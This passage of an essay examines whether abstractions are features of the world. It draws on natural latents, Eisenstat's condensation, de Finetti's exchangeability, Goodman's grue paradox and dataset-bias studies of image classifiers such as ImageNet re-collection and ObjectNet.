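It does not remove the firs. If a tenth of an endless forest is fir, each fir resembles infinitely many other trees, so the firs are not a finite set of exceptions. The facts about firs can still be learned after any finite number of trees is removed, so they are tail information. Any latent that meets the weaker condition must determine tail information almost completely.

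A reader suggested varying the permitted error instead. If two trees may share up to 1.5 bits given the latent, facts about trees in general are enough in the example above. If they may share only 0.1 bits, the trees must be divided into species, each with its own latent. Applying the same procedure to those latents would produce genera, and eventually a single latent for all trees. The permitted error then sets the level of detail, as the width of the ranges did for a coin's bias.

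### Latents over latents

On this hierarchical view, "tree" is a latent over species, and each species is a latent over its trees. To learn about trees in general, an observer needs to sample many species more than many trees. Measuring a thousand firs gives the average height of firs to within 0.1 metres but leaves the average across species uncertain by about 10 metres, because all firs share the peculiarities of their species. Measuring one tree from each of a hundred species gives the average across species to within about one metre.

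Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, is a more general framework for such structures. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions using notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A clerk must fetch every notebook with a tag matching any of a visitor's questions, and the aim is to keep the total amount of text small. Because visitors may ask several questions at once, material that two answers have in common belongs in a shared notebook. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics, for example, can share a notebook on differential equations.

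If each question concerns one tree, the best arrangement has a notebook on trees in general, one on firs, one on acacias, and a thin one for each individual tree. Someone who asks about two firs gets the facts about firs once, and someone who asks about an acacia doesn't get them.

The theory allows a latent for every subset of the observed variables, though most of these latents are empty. In *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) work through an example with 36 points on a plane, arranged in four clusters that form two groups. For any subset of the points, they add up the information in all the latents that contribute to it and compare the total with the information in the points themselves. If one large latent generates everything, the total is close only for the full set, because describing even a single point requires the whole latent.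 With separate latents for the group centres, the cluster centres and the clusters' common shape, the total is close for most subsets. Gillen and Chiang also prove that a natural latent is the special case with one shared latent and no levels between it and the individual variables.

A perfect condensation requires any single observation to determine every latent above it, so one fir would have to reveal everything general about firs and about trees. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes this so that an observer may need a minimum number of observations to recover a latent. A one-to-one match between two people's latents then requires the sets of observations under different latents to differ by more than that number. If it takes 50 trees to learn the facts about a kind of tree, and 990 of a forest's 1,000 firs are silver firs, the theorem can't guarantee that two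 people will draw the same line between "fir" and "silver fir", because the two sets differ by only 10 trees.

Condensation also allows categories that cut across each other. Trees in one garden share soil and a gardener, but a garden may contain several species and a species may grow in many gardens, so no single hierarchy includes both groupings. Eisenstat's example of an approximate condensation has the same pattern. Each observation is the sum of rolls of two biased dice from a bag, so each die affects its own set of observations and these sets overlap. He calls the example somewhat artificial and says the theory needs better ones.

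### De Finetti's answer of 1938

De Finetti had considered samples of several kinds long before, in a 1938 paper available in English as *On the condition of partial exchangeability* (1971). It starts from two coins. If the coins seem identical, all the tosses are exchangeable. If they are completely different, the tosses form two separate exchangeable sequences, and results from one coin give no information about the other. Most real cases fall in between. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) lists more of his examples, including one coin tossed by two people, or at different temperatures and air pressures.

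Partial exchangeability means that reordering the tosses of either coin leaves the probability unchanged, but swapping a toss of one coin with a toss of the other may not. Suppose the first coin gives a heads in m tosses and the second gives b heads in n. If the tosses of both coins could continue for ever, then

P(results) = ∫ θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ᵃ φᵇ(1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵇ μ(dθ, dφ),

where θ and φ are the two biases and μ is a joint mixing distribution over the pair. The relation between the coins is entirely in μ. If μ allows only pairs with θ = φ, all the tosses are exchangeable. If θ and φ are independent under μ, the coins have nothing to do with each other. De Finetti called the connection between the groups an "analogy" and, as *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) quotes him, regarded full exchangeability as only "a limiting case" of it.

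For a forest, the groups are species, and the pair of biases becomes a list of facts about each species. Given the list, all the trees are independent, and any two large sets that each contain many trees of every species will both reveal the list. An analogy between species helps most when data are scarce. If an observer knows the average height across species and wants to estimate the average for firs, the best estimate gives the average across species a weight of 8% after one fir and less than 1% after ten. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) notes the general pattern that results from one coin affect predictions about another, but not for long once the other coin has its own results.

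The formula has no variable for "tree". A single forest is only one draw from μ, so it can't determine μ. If the species are exchangeable, and more could always be added, de Finetti's theorem applies a second time. This gives the two-level hierarchy again, in which the facts about each species are independent draws from a shared distribution, the general concept of a tree. Exchangeability is doubtful for real species, since firs are more like spruces than acacias, and handling that would take another level for families.

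With partial exchangeability, the statistician also has to divide the samples into groups. *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences* (2009) groups subjects by a characteristic "we consider relevant", such as whether they are men or women. Someone who uses partial exchangeability to define "fir" therefore has to know already which trees are firs.

### Collecting dogs before knowing what a dog is

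The same complaint applies to the dogs. A reader objected that if you must collect a thousand dogs before you can define "dog", the definition presupposes the concept it is meant to explain.

Wentworth replies that only some circular definitions are empty. Two different equations can each define one of two unknowns in terms of the other and still have a definite solution. Clustering works this way. One rule assigns each animal to a category based on what the categories are like, and another determines what the categories are like from the animals in them. The two constructions from the spreadsheet supply these rules, because an animal's category membership is a latent across its features and a category's general properties are a latent across animals.

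Suppose someone has three cats weighing 4, 5 and 6 kg and three large dogs weighing 28, 30 and 32 kg, without any labels, and wants two categories. Each animal must join the category with the nearest average weight, and each average must come from the category's current members. Of the 31 ways to split six animals into two groups, only the split between cats and dogs satisfies both rules.

If we add three medium dogs of 17 kg each, there are 255 possible splits, and two of them satisfy the circular definition's rules. One puts the medium dogs with the large dogs, and the other puts them with the cats. Adding enough columns in which every dog differs from every cat, such as barking and many stretches of DNA, eliminates the split that groups the medium dogs with the cats.

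The reader replied that this only moves the problem from choosing objects to choosing properties, since one has to know about dogs to know that fur and barking are worth recording. Wentworth agrees that the choice of properties is a separate matter, but argues that it makes little difference for real categories. Someone who clusters animals by genome gets roughly the same cluster of dogs as someone who clusters them by face, fur and bark. He proposes looking for clusters that persist when the properties change.

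That helps only if the columns are reasonably varied, and people can construct perverse ones, such as "grue" in the puzzle about emeralds. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* calls the choice of features probably the biggest gap in its model of rigid objects. Its preferred starting point is that different minds agree on which things are near which others in space and time. A mind could then build up from small neighbouring regions as its lowest-level features. This approach uses distance to choose the columns, even though exchangeable samples were supposed to replace distance across rows.

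### Grey dogs with three legs

Another reader asked about the other sets of dogs one could collect. Every subset has its own general properties. Grey three-legged dogs, for instance, share a colour and a number of legs as well as everything that all dogs share. A set of three hundred dogs has more subsets than the observable universe has atoms, so no mind could learn a latent for each.

The columns offer one way to choose. Suppose a tenth of dogs are grey and, independently, one in 200 has three legs. Without the column for legs, the label "grey with three legs" loses about 73% of its information, whereas the iris label lost at most 11% when any one measurement was missing. The grey three-legged label also predicts nothing else about the dog, so it leaves any connections between the other features as strong as before. "Husky" is a much better label because an observer can tell a husky from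 its coat, ears, eyes or DNA, and each of these helps to predict the others.

Condensation gives a similar result by counting text. The latent for grey three-legged dogs is available but stays empty, because the notebooks on dogs, greyness and missing legs already contain everything those dogs share. By contrast, a notebook on huskies saves a clerk from fetching the same facts about coats and ears for every husky.

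The dogs proposal comes from researchers who also have a stricter criterion, which they illustrate with a customer and a bartender who have to agree on types of drink. Both divide the drinks so that those in each group share a latent variable and different groups are independent. If such a division exists, it is unique, because any two drinks that are not independent must go in the same group. Real drinks all share something, such as being liquids in glasses, so every drink would end up in one group. The criterion gives useful types only if the customer and the bartender first set aside the same common background knowledge.

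These tests rank categories by how well they predict. A reviewer of the customer-and-bartender argument objected that people also choose categories based on what they care about. The reviewer suggested that rate-distortion theory, which studies how short a description can be when some errors are allowed, might capture part of this. For someone who makes wheelchairs for dogs, "three-legged" is an important category even if it predicts nothing about a dog except its number of legs.

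## Green and "grue" emeralds

Treating samples as exchangeable removes the need to decide which are near each other, but someone still has to decide how to describe them. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word, "grue", to show how much depends on that decision. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped.

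Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore grue. Most people take these observations as good evidence that the first emerald examined after the date will be green. But the observations also fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, which predicts that it will be blue.

An obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date and the definition of "green" doesn't. In *Random Emeralds*, Neth recalls Goodman's reply that this depends on the words a person starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

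Which samples look interchangeable depends on the words used to describe them. Suppose someone examines two emeralds before the date and two after it. If the order of grue and bleen emeralds doesn't matter, "grue, grue, bleen, bleen" must be as probable as "grue, bleen, grue, bleen". In ordinary colours, the first sequence is four green emeralds and the second is green, blue, blue, green. If instead the order of green and blue doesn't matter, and the mixing distribution is uniform, the first sequence has probability 1/5 and the second 1/30.

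### Exchangeable in both vocabularies

One way to avoid choosing between the vocabularies would be to require exchangeability in both. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the i-th emerald examined is green and 0 if it is blue, and let Yᵢ be 1 if it is grue and 0 if it is bleen. Then Yᵢ = Xᵢ for emeralds examined before the date, and Yᵢ = 1 − Xᵢ for those examined after it. Suppose that both sequences are infinitely exchangeable and that at least one emerald is examined before the date.

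1. Because the X's are exchangeable, every pair of them has the same covariance, v. By de Finetti's theorem, v is the variance of the bias Θ, the long-run share of green emeralds.
2. For one emerald before the date and one after it, the covariance of the Y's is −v, because only one of the two variables has changed sign. For two emeralds after the date, both have changed sign, so the covariance is v.
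3. Because the Y's are exchangeable too, these covariances must be equal. So v = −v, which means v = 0. The bias then has a single fixed value p, and the emeralds are independent.
4. An early emerald is grue with probability p and a late one with probability 1 − p. These must also be equal, so p = ½.

The emeralds' colors are therefore like independent flips of a fair coin. Someone with these beliefs who has seen 99 green emeralds still gives the hundredth an even chance of being blue. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, calls this the "Hume point", after David Hume, who doubted that experience could justify any prediction.

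Finite sequences are a small exception. With only two emeralds, Neth finds a line of probability assignments that are exchangeable in both vocabularies. One gives ⅓ each to two greens and two blues, and ⅙ to each mixed order. For longer finite sequences, the qualifying assignments are those whose probabilities depend only on whether the number of greens is odd or even. Someone certain that the number is even could predict the last emerald after seeing all the others, but nothing before that. If the sequence could continue for even one more emerald without breaking either symmetry, the existing ones would have to behave like fair coin flips.

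Anyone who expects to learn from emeralds therefore cannot treat the samples as exchangeable in both the green and the grue vocabulary, so calling them alike means favouring one way of describing them.

Suppose Alice's beliefs are exchangeable for green and Bob's are exchangeable for grue, both with a uniform mixing distribution. After 100 green emeralds, all observed before the date, Alice gives a probability of 101/102, or about 99%, that the next one will be green. Bob is equally confident that it will be grue, which after the date means blue. The theorem that guarantees a translation between observers' latents doesn't apply to them, because it assumes that both assign the same probabilities to the observations.

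The errors in bits don't show who is right either. Alice's latent is the long-run share of green emeralds, and Bob's is the long-run share of grue ones. For 1,000 emeralds before the date and 1,000 after, each calculates a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of half a bit, the same as for the coin's bias.

If the first emerald after the date is green, an onlooker who had thought Alice and Bob equally likely to be right would now favour Alice by 101 to 1. But one can always define a version of grue with a later date, so some rival to "green" remains untested.

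### A judgement by a believer

De Finetti regarded exchangeability as a person's judgement about the samples. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) explains his slogan "Probability does not exist" as meaning that probabilities express a person's beliefs about reality and are not a property of reality. Exchangeability restricts those beliefs, and the restriction is neither true nor false. A person who accepts it must be practically certain that the share of green emeralds will settle at some value in the long run, but the physical world may not match that belief.

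On this view, chance comes from belief. In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz (2025) explains the view's appeal by imagining a God who sets a dial to fix a coin's chance of heads and then separately chooses how each flip lands. Any setting between 0 and 1 is compatible with any sequence of flips, so it is hard to see why the flips should be evidence about the dial. The puzzle disappears if a belief about the coin's chance is only a summary of exchangeable beliefs about flips. The usual rule for learning about the chance then follows from de Finetti's theorem.

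Skyrms's *Grades of Inductive Skepticism* (2014) applies de Finetti's theorem to doubts about induction. Someone with exchangeable beliefs must expect, with probability 1, to learn the long-run frequency, so they can't consistently doubt that experience is a guide. However, what counts as repeating the same experiment is "up to you". According to Neth's account of Skyrms, green and grue correspond to different judgements about this, and there is no objective reason to prefer one.

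Someone can also be certain that they will learn the truth and never learn it. Bob's position on grue is like that of a person Skyrms describes, who is convinced that a coin favours heads. If the coin's chance of heads is actually ¼, this person will never find out, although they remain certain that they will learn the true chance.

In *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, Schwarz calls this kind of answer capitulation. He thinks the problem is to explain why it is irrational to expect a white raven after seeing 100 black ones. He suspects that Skyrms would say only that this looks irrational to people with our symmetries.

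If exchangeability is a judgement, the world alone does not determine the abstraction. But Alice and anyone else who treats green emeralds as alike will use the same latent, the long-run share of green, even if they start with different mixing distributions. Poirier describes starting with different distributions as agreeing to disagree about priors. Their agreement on the latent does not explain why so many people make the same judgement, and part of the reason may predate language. *Learning and Projectibility* remarks that grue is no problem for animals because they never consider it, though they too must generalize from some features and not others.

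### A symmetry of the process

Others take exchangeability to reflect something about how the samples arise. Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, argues that past emeralds are evidence about the next one only given some assumption about the process that colours them. Observing green emeralds makes it more likely that the next is green only if past and future colours covary positively. If the next emerald must be green or blue, whatever raises the probability of green lowers the probability of grue by the same amount. A natural reason to expect a positive covariance is that emeralds share a microstructure that determines their colour.

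Such reasons sometimes favour a word like "grue". *On projecting grue* (1976) argues that nobody can rule grue out in advance, because whether to project it depends on how the sample is random. For example, someone who picks leaves from a maple throughout the year would do well to project "green if picked before October, red otherwise".

Neth's *Random Emeralds* derives exchangeability from two conditions. First, the sampling is random, so every order of examination is equally likely. Second, colour is "observation-independent", meaning that knowing which emeralds are green gives no information about when anyone will examine them. If green emeralds are lighter and lie nearer the surface, miners find them earlier and the derivation fails.

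When both conditions hold, the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue is very improbable from the start, because it requires the greens and blues to arrive in one particular order. If someone will examine ten emeralds, five of them before the date, the 252 ways to arrange five greens and five blues are equally likely, so "all grue" has a probability of at most 1/252. With 50 emeralds and still five before the date, the limit is about one in two million. The conditions set no such limit on the probability of "all green".

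A defender of grue could try the same argument with the words swapped. Neth replies with an example of two emeralds, a and b, that are both blue with probability 60% and both green with probability 40%. Learning that a is green doesn't change the probability that it is examined first. But if we learn that a is grue, it is either green and examined first or blue and examined second. The blue case is more likely, at 60%, so learning that a is grue does change the probability that it is examined first, and grue fails the second condition.

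The reply works only for someone who already believes that the emeralds would have had the same colours in any order of examination. Bob believes this about grue, and under his probabilities an emerald's being green is evidence about when it was examined. Neth accepts that one can't force Bob to change his mind, but argues that Bob's position requires an inexplicable link between an emerald's colour and when it is examined, almost like a belief in magic. Neth leaves open what justifies beliefs about independence and suggests that they may have no objective grounds.

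If the symmetry is real, the latent is a feature of the world. The Curie-Weiss magnet is the clearest case, because its energy stays the same when any two spins are swapped. For emeralds, the evidence for the symmetry has to come from mineralogy, because de Finetti's theorem assumes the symmetry and only establishes what follows from it.

### Which labels to attend to

Samples can be exchangeable in one respect and not in another. Lindley and Novick show this in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1979, published in a journal in 1981) with a medical trial of 80 patients. Of the 40 treated patients, 50% recovered, compared with 40% of the 40 untreated. Yet the treated recovered less often than the untreated among both men (60% against 70%) and women (20% against 30%). The treatment looks better overall because men recovered more often than women with or without it, and 30 of the treated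 patients were men, compared with 10 of the untreated.

Suppose a new patient is equally likely to be a man or a woman. Lindley and Novick treat this patient as exchangeable with earlier patients of the same sex who had the same treatment. The chance of recovery is then 40% with treatment and 50% without it, so the patient should refuse.

Lindley and Novick then keep the numbers and change the labels. The treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. The answer is now the opposite, and the white variety is the better choice, although it does worse among both tall and short plants. The variety affects how tall a plant grows, so a new white plant is exchangeable with all the earlier white plants in height and yield together. Lindley and Novick avoided explaining the difference in terms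 of causes, because they thought nobody had defined causation well enough.

The direction of a prediction also matters. Suppose a test detects 80% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 30% of healthy people. Where 20% of people have the disease, a person who tests positive has a 40% chance of having it. A patient from a city where half the people have the disease may be exchangeable with earlier patients in test result given disease, but not in disease given test result. If that patient tests positive, the chance of disease is 73%.

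An observer's knowledge can also break a symmetry, even if the objects themselves don't change. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling (2022)* reports that in 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to treating schools as exchangeable because records showed that they differed widely. Poirier quotes a textbook's opposite view that "ignorance implies exchangeability". Someone with only a list of average scores has no reason to treat one school differently from another until they learn which schools serve rich districts.

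On Lindley and Novick's account, a set of objects has no abstraction until someone specifies the variables and the new case to which the conclusions should apply. Even then, the choice of abstraction is constrained by facts about the world, since the wrong choice in the trial would lead patients to accept a harmful treatment.

### Beliefs with no symmetry

Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails, alternating for 20 flips. Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, would expect heads next, because the coin may well be alternating. Exchangeable beliefs can't produce this prediction, since they depend only on the number of heads and tails. Schwarz concludes that rational beliefs are not exchangeable, and doubts that they have even weaker symmetries, such as partial exchangeability.

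Even a slight suspicion that the flips alternate can outweigh exchangeable beliefs. A uniform mixing distribution gives any particular sequence of ten heads and ten tails a probability of about one in 3.9 million. A person who gave strict alternation starting with heads a prior probability of one in 1,000, and otherwise held those exchangeable beliefs, would favour it by almost 4,000 to 1 after seeing 20 flips that fit it.

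As a repair, Schwarz suggests that a person could divide their beliefs between a list of simple patterns and everything else. If the list is finite, the beliefs about everything else can still be a mixture of i.i.d. flips, because any finite set of infinite sequences has probability zero under a mixture of coins with biases strictly between 0 and 1. De Finetti's latent variable then applies only to the beliefs about everything else.

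*De Finetti's Gambit* proposes another origin for the symmetry. Fifty coin flips have about 1.1 quadrillion possible sequences, too many for a brain to store and update a probability for each. A distribution over the coin's chance can be stored as two numbers, and each flip adds 1 to one of them. Schwarz conjectures that brains do something like this. Chances would then be part of our model of the world, though they look like facts about the world itself.

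This does not make every statement about chance a matter of opinion. The model can include people and their beliefs without making the half-life of radium-227 depend on what they think. But if one scientist's beliefs imply a half-life of 42 seconds and another's imply 42 years, Schwarz wants to be able to call the second scientist wrong. To do so, he appeals to objective standards for a person's starting beliefs, which he doesn't specify.

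If Schwarz's conjecture is right, minds with similar limits might well arrive at similar abstractions. A mind with far more memory would have less reason to adopt them, and a mind could also save memory by storing the proportion of emeralds that are grue. Saving memory explains why beliefs have some symmetry, but not why they use green rather than grue.

### Many choices of variables

On the choice of columns for dogs, Wentworth replied that a good abstraction survives many different choices of variables. Proponents of natural latents make a similar argument about vehicles. Minivans and pickup trucks form separate clusters, which people could merge by building many vehicles in between, but not just by thinking differently about the vehicles already on the road.

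Part of this stability can be proved. Mediation and redundancy depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so renaming the outcomes within each part changes neither. If Bob adopted Alice's probabilities but kept his own words, early emeralds would be grue with probability Θ and late ones with probability 1 − Θ. The emeralds would not be exchangeable with respect to grue, but Θ would still be a natural latent between an early batch and a late one. This illustrates Neth's point that someone can speak in terms of grue without reasoning in terms of it.

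The stability fails when a new description moves information from one part to another. In the grid example, X₁ and X₂ each run from 1 to 10 and always fall in the same half, so they share 1 bit. Replacing X₂ with its position within its half, from 1 to 5, loses no information about the pair, because X₁ still identifies the half. But X₁ and the new variable are independent, and their natural latent becomes a constant.

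So no abstraction can survive every choice of variables, and the reply has to restrict the choices. We can't do that by counting votes among vocabularies. For 101 emeralds, we can invent a vocabulary for each way of swapping the colour words on some of them. Only four of these vocabularies use a single word for the first 100 green emeralds. In two of them the next emerald must be green to get the same word, and in the other two it must be blue. If we average Alice's beliefs over all the vocabularies, she again treats the colours as fair coin flips.

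Adding more measurements does not help rule out grue unless something also restricts which ones are allowed. An emerald's colour agrees with its spectrum and its chromium content, but someone could define a version of each that switches on the same date as grue, and those versions would agree with one another equally well.

The reply supports the claim that abstractions are features of the world only if the acceptable variables can be chosen without relying on the abstraction in question. One could choose whatever a given set of instruments records, or fall back on nearness in space, but either choice needs a reason why different minds would start from it.

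It would then have to show that observers with different acceptable variables find nearly the same latent. The test on iris flowers could not show this because both runs used the same four measurements. A stronger test would give one run only the petal measurements and the other only the sepal measurements, then measure how much uncertainty about one run's labels remains after seeing the other's. The researchers would also need to repeat the comparison on flowers collected later, because agreement among old measurements cannot rule out a change on a future date.

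## Photographs of one type of object

Using photographs partly settles the choice of variables, because a camera records every scene as a grid of pixels. Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 photographs of chairs, shuffles them and treats them as far apart from one another. If the collection could be extended indefinitely, de Finetti's theorem guarantees a latent variable, most of which can be inferred from any large batch of the photographs.

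That latent contains everything the photographs have in common. Chairs have seats, so it includes facts about seats. People mostly photograph a chair upright, near the centre of the frame and from standing height, so it also includes those habits. It includes the usual image size on the website that hosted the pictures, and the taste of whoever picked them. Few people would count the habits, the image size or the picker's taste as part of the concept of a chair, but the mediation and redundancy conditions do not distinguish them from facts about seats.

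### Grass behind the chair

Suppose 1,000 of the photographs come from a website where 90% of the pictures show grass behind the chair, and the other 1,000 come from a website where 30% do. In the pooled file, 60% show grass.

If the researcher shuffles the file and cuts it into two halves, the share of grass in each half will typically be within about 1.1 percentage points of 60%, so "about 60% grass" looks like a stable fact about photographs of chairs. If the researcher instead splits the file by website, the share of grass in the two halves differs by 60 points, about 27 times the typical gap between random halves.

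The 60% figure depends on the proportions in which the researcher pooled photographs from the two websites. It would have been 84% with nine photographs from the first website for every one from the second. Neither website has a figure of 60%, and the pooled figure can't be used to predict the figure for a third website.

If photographs from the two websites were exchangeable with each other, nobody could use a photograph to guess which website it came from. Here, guessing "the first website" whenever there is grass, and "the second" otherwise, is right 80% of the time. Checking whether a computer can guess the source of an image is therefore a test of exchangeability, even when nobody knows in advance how the photographs differ.

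### Guessing the source

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, ran this test on 12 collections used for object recognition. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels, on 1,000 images from each collection. It named the right collection for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

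Some of the collections had different purposes, such as city scenes or single objects, which could explain the result. The test was therefore repeated with only cars, cropped from the images in five collections. The classifier was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

They also trained classifiers to pick out images containing cars, each on one collection, and tested each classifier on six collections. The average score was 53.4% on the collection used for training and 27.5% on the others. The gap remains when the test images are held fixed, so differences in difficulty between collections could explain only part of it. On images from ImageNet, a large database of photographs sorted into categories, a classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4%, while classifiers trained on other collections averaged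 29.4%. The other five collections show the same pattern.

The images without cars in a collection also affect what a classifier learns about "car". When Torralba and Efros tested car and person detectors on background images from all six collections instead of one, performance fell by about 20% for three popular collections. They thought it impossible to measure a collection's bias directly, because any sample of the real visual world used for comparison would be another collection with its own bias.

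Later collections are far larger, and their makers hoped they would be less biased. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three collections of web images, using a million training images from each. Their classifier was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, they trained a network to tell apart several random subsets of one collection. It could do so only by memorizing individual images, which doesn't help with new ones. The random halves of the chair file are indistinguishable for the same reason.

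Liu and He argued that their classifier had learned something about the content of the images. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced most of the accuracy to image size. The three collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing an image to a standard size leaves faint traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in one of the collections. Three trained classifiers each assigned between 746 and 831 of them to that collection. Classifiers trained only on the traces left by resizing were right 88–89% of the time, slightly more often than those trained on the images themselves.

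To measure differences in content, they sorted the images into three groups by visual similarity, without using the source labels. The groups matched the collections for 47% of the images, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers concluded that the collections differ much less in content than earlier tests suggested. However, their grouping method finds the largest differences among images, such as people against landscapes, and could miss a difference in how often grass appears. A simple classifier trained on the same visual features identified the source collection correctly 67% of the time, although that too may partly reflect image size.

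Exchangeability across the collections fails whether they differ in content or in image size. If only the image size differs, a researcher can correct for it without deciding what a chair is. Correcting for grass is harder, because someone has to judge whether standing on grass is part of being a garden chair.

### Collecting the photographs again

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a second test set for ImageNet. They took new photographs from the same site, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, used similar search terms, and gave paid workers the same instructions for choosing images. When they tested existing models on 10,000 of the new images, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

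The researchers considered three explanations for the lower accuracy on the new images. With so many images, chance could account for only about one percentage point. Years of tuning models to the old test images seemed an unlikely cause, because the newest models should then have lost the most accuracy, and they lost slightly less than older ones. The remaining explanation was a difference between the two sets of images. The researchers could recover the original accuracy almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images, so small choices in how workers filter photographs are enough to produce a gap of this size. The assumption that the old and new images were exchangeable was false, even though the researchers had done their best to make it true.

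In the same year, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues took the opposite approach in *ObjectNet* and tried to remove photographers' habits. They asked people to photograph objects in their own homes, with the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint assigned at random, and collected 50,000 images of 313 types of object. A large batch of ObjectNet chairs shows that chairs can appear at any angle, whereas a batch from ImageNet shows that they usually stand upright. The performance of models trained on ImageNet dropped by 40–45% on the new images. Random assignment removes only the habits that someone thought to randomize, and the ObjectNet photographs were still all taken in people's homes.

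Current models do much better, though not equally well on both tests. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model trained on images without labels, and tests it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained for ImageNet on the fixed model's output. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 5.4 billion pairs of images and text. It can also classify images "zero-shot", by matching them to written labels without training on ImageNet's labels. The table compares these models with the best one from 2018. The "Expected" column uses the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to older models, which predicts accuracy on the new images as 1.11 times accuracy on the old images, minus 20.2 points.

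| Model | ImageNet (%) | Re-collected images (%) | Expected (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2018 | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | – |
| DINOv2, linear probe | 87.3 | 79.5 | 76.7 | 66.4 |
| DINOv3, linear probe | 88.4 | 81.4 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| Perception Encoder, linear probe | 89.3 | 81.6 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| Perception Encoder, zero-shot | 85.4 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 88.2 |

The newer models beat the old trend by roughly three to six points, but they still lose five to eight points on photographs that researchers collected to match the originals.

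The two rows for Perception Encoder use the same model. Training a final classifier on ImageNet's photographs raises its accuracy on ImageNet by four points and lowers it on ObjectNet by eight, as one would expect if the extra layer learned patterns particular to those photographs along with ImageNet's categories. Part of the difference may come from the evaluations, which may have given the model different lists of labels to choose from. The zero-shot figure covers only the 113 types of object that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and the model scores 79.0% on all 313.

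Models may also score high on ObjectNet because the billions of web images they learned from already include chairs at odd angles. They would then have learned from a broader sample without being any better at generalizing beyond it. *LAION-C* (2025) similarly notes that researchers have not explored how far models trained on web-scale data generalize.

On some tasks, models still score much lower on real photographs than on clean images. *PoseBench* (2026) tests whether models can find images that show an object in the same pose. The scores of ten model families fell by 21% to 40% when real photographs replaced template images. DINOv2's score fell the least.

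### Whether different models learn the same thing

If abstractions are properties of the world, models that learn from different photographs should develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues as evidence that modern neural networks largely converge in this way. They also cite the success of grafting and merging, in which engineers combine parts or parameters of separately trained networks.

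Agreement between models can have other causes, though. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks with very different designs to guess the source of an image. All three learned to rely on the traces that resizing leaves in a file, and they made similar mistakes, mostly on images whose size was common in more than one collection.

Representations can also retain the source of an image when the model isn't trained to identify it. Liu and He trained a model on several collections without labels for the source of each image. They then froze the model and trained one linear layer on its output, which predicted the source with 78% accuracy. So two models could agree closely even if both also encode features specific to the source websites, alongside the objects.

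Similar accuracy is weak evidence of convergence. With linear probes, DINOv3 and Perception Encoder classify 79% and 80% of ObjectNet's images correctly, but two classifiers with those scores could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 41% of the images. As with the iris flowers, a better test would train the two models on different data, such as photographs from different websites, and measure how well one model's representation of a chair predicts the other's. In a crude version of this test, the car classifiers of 2011 often missed the cars in collections they weren't trained on.

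### Keeping what every source shares

The simplest fix is to assume partial exchangeability, meaning that photographs are exchangeable within each website but not across websites. Each website then has its own latent, and the researcher keeps only what the latents have in common. The researcher therefore keeps the share of photographs that show a seat, which is nearly the same on both websites, and drops the share that show grass, which is 90% on one and 30% on the other.

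In terms of natural latents, each website becomes one observed part, and what remains is redundant across the two websites. But it no longer mediates between photographs from the same website. If two photographs come from the same unknown website, seeing grass in one makes grass in the other more likely, and the two photographs share about 0.10 bits of information about grass. The model needs a second latent for each website to explain this dependence.

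Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, built a classifier this way. It learns one set of weights shared by all the collections, meant to represent the visual world, and a separate bias vector for each collection.

The method needs enough sources, and they must differ in the habits it is meant to remove. Suppose each website independently has some habit with probability 1/2. Two websites will match half the time, and the habit (or its absence) will then look like part of the concept. Ten websites will all match only once in 512 cases. But if every photographer on the internet photographs chairs from standing height, adding websites will not remove that viewpoint. The method can also remove too much. For example, if one website sells only dining chairs, the sources no longer all share the fact that some chairs have wheels.

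### Weighting the samples

Another repair keeps all the photographs and corrects for how each source selected them. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *De Finetti's Theorem and Related Results for Infinite Weighted Exchangeable Sequences*, study samples whose joint probability becomes symmetric after one divides out a known weight for each sample. In symbols,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁(x₁) · … · λₙ(xₙ) · g(x₁, …, xₙ),

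where reordering the samples leaves g unchanged. The weight λᵢ(x) describes how strongly the i-th sample's source favours the value x. If all the weights are constant, this is ordinary exchangeability.

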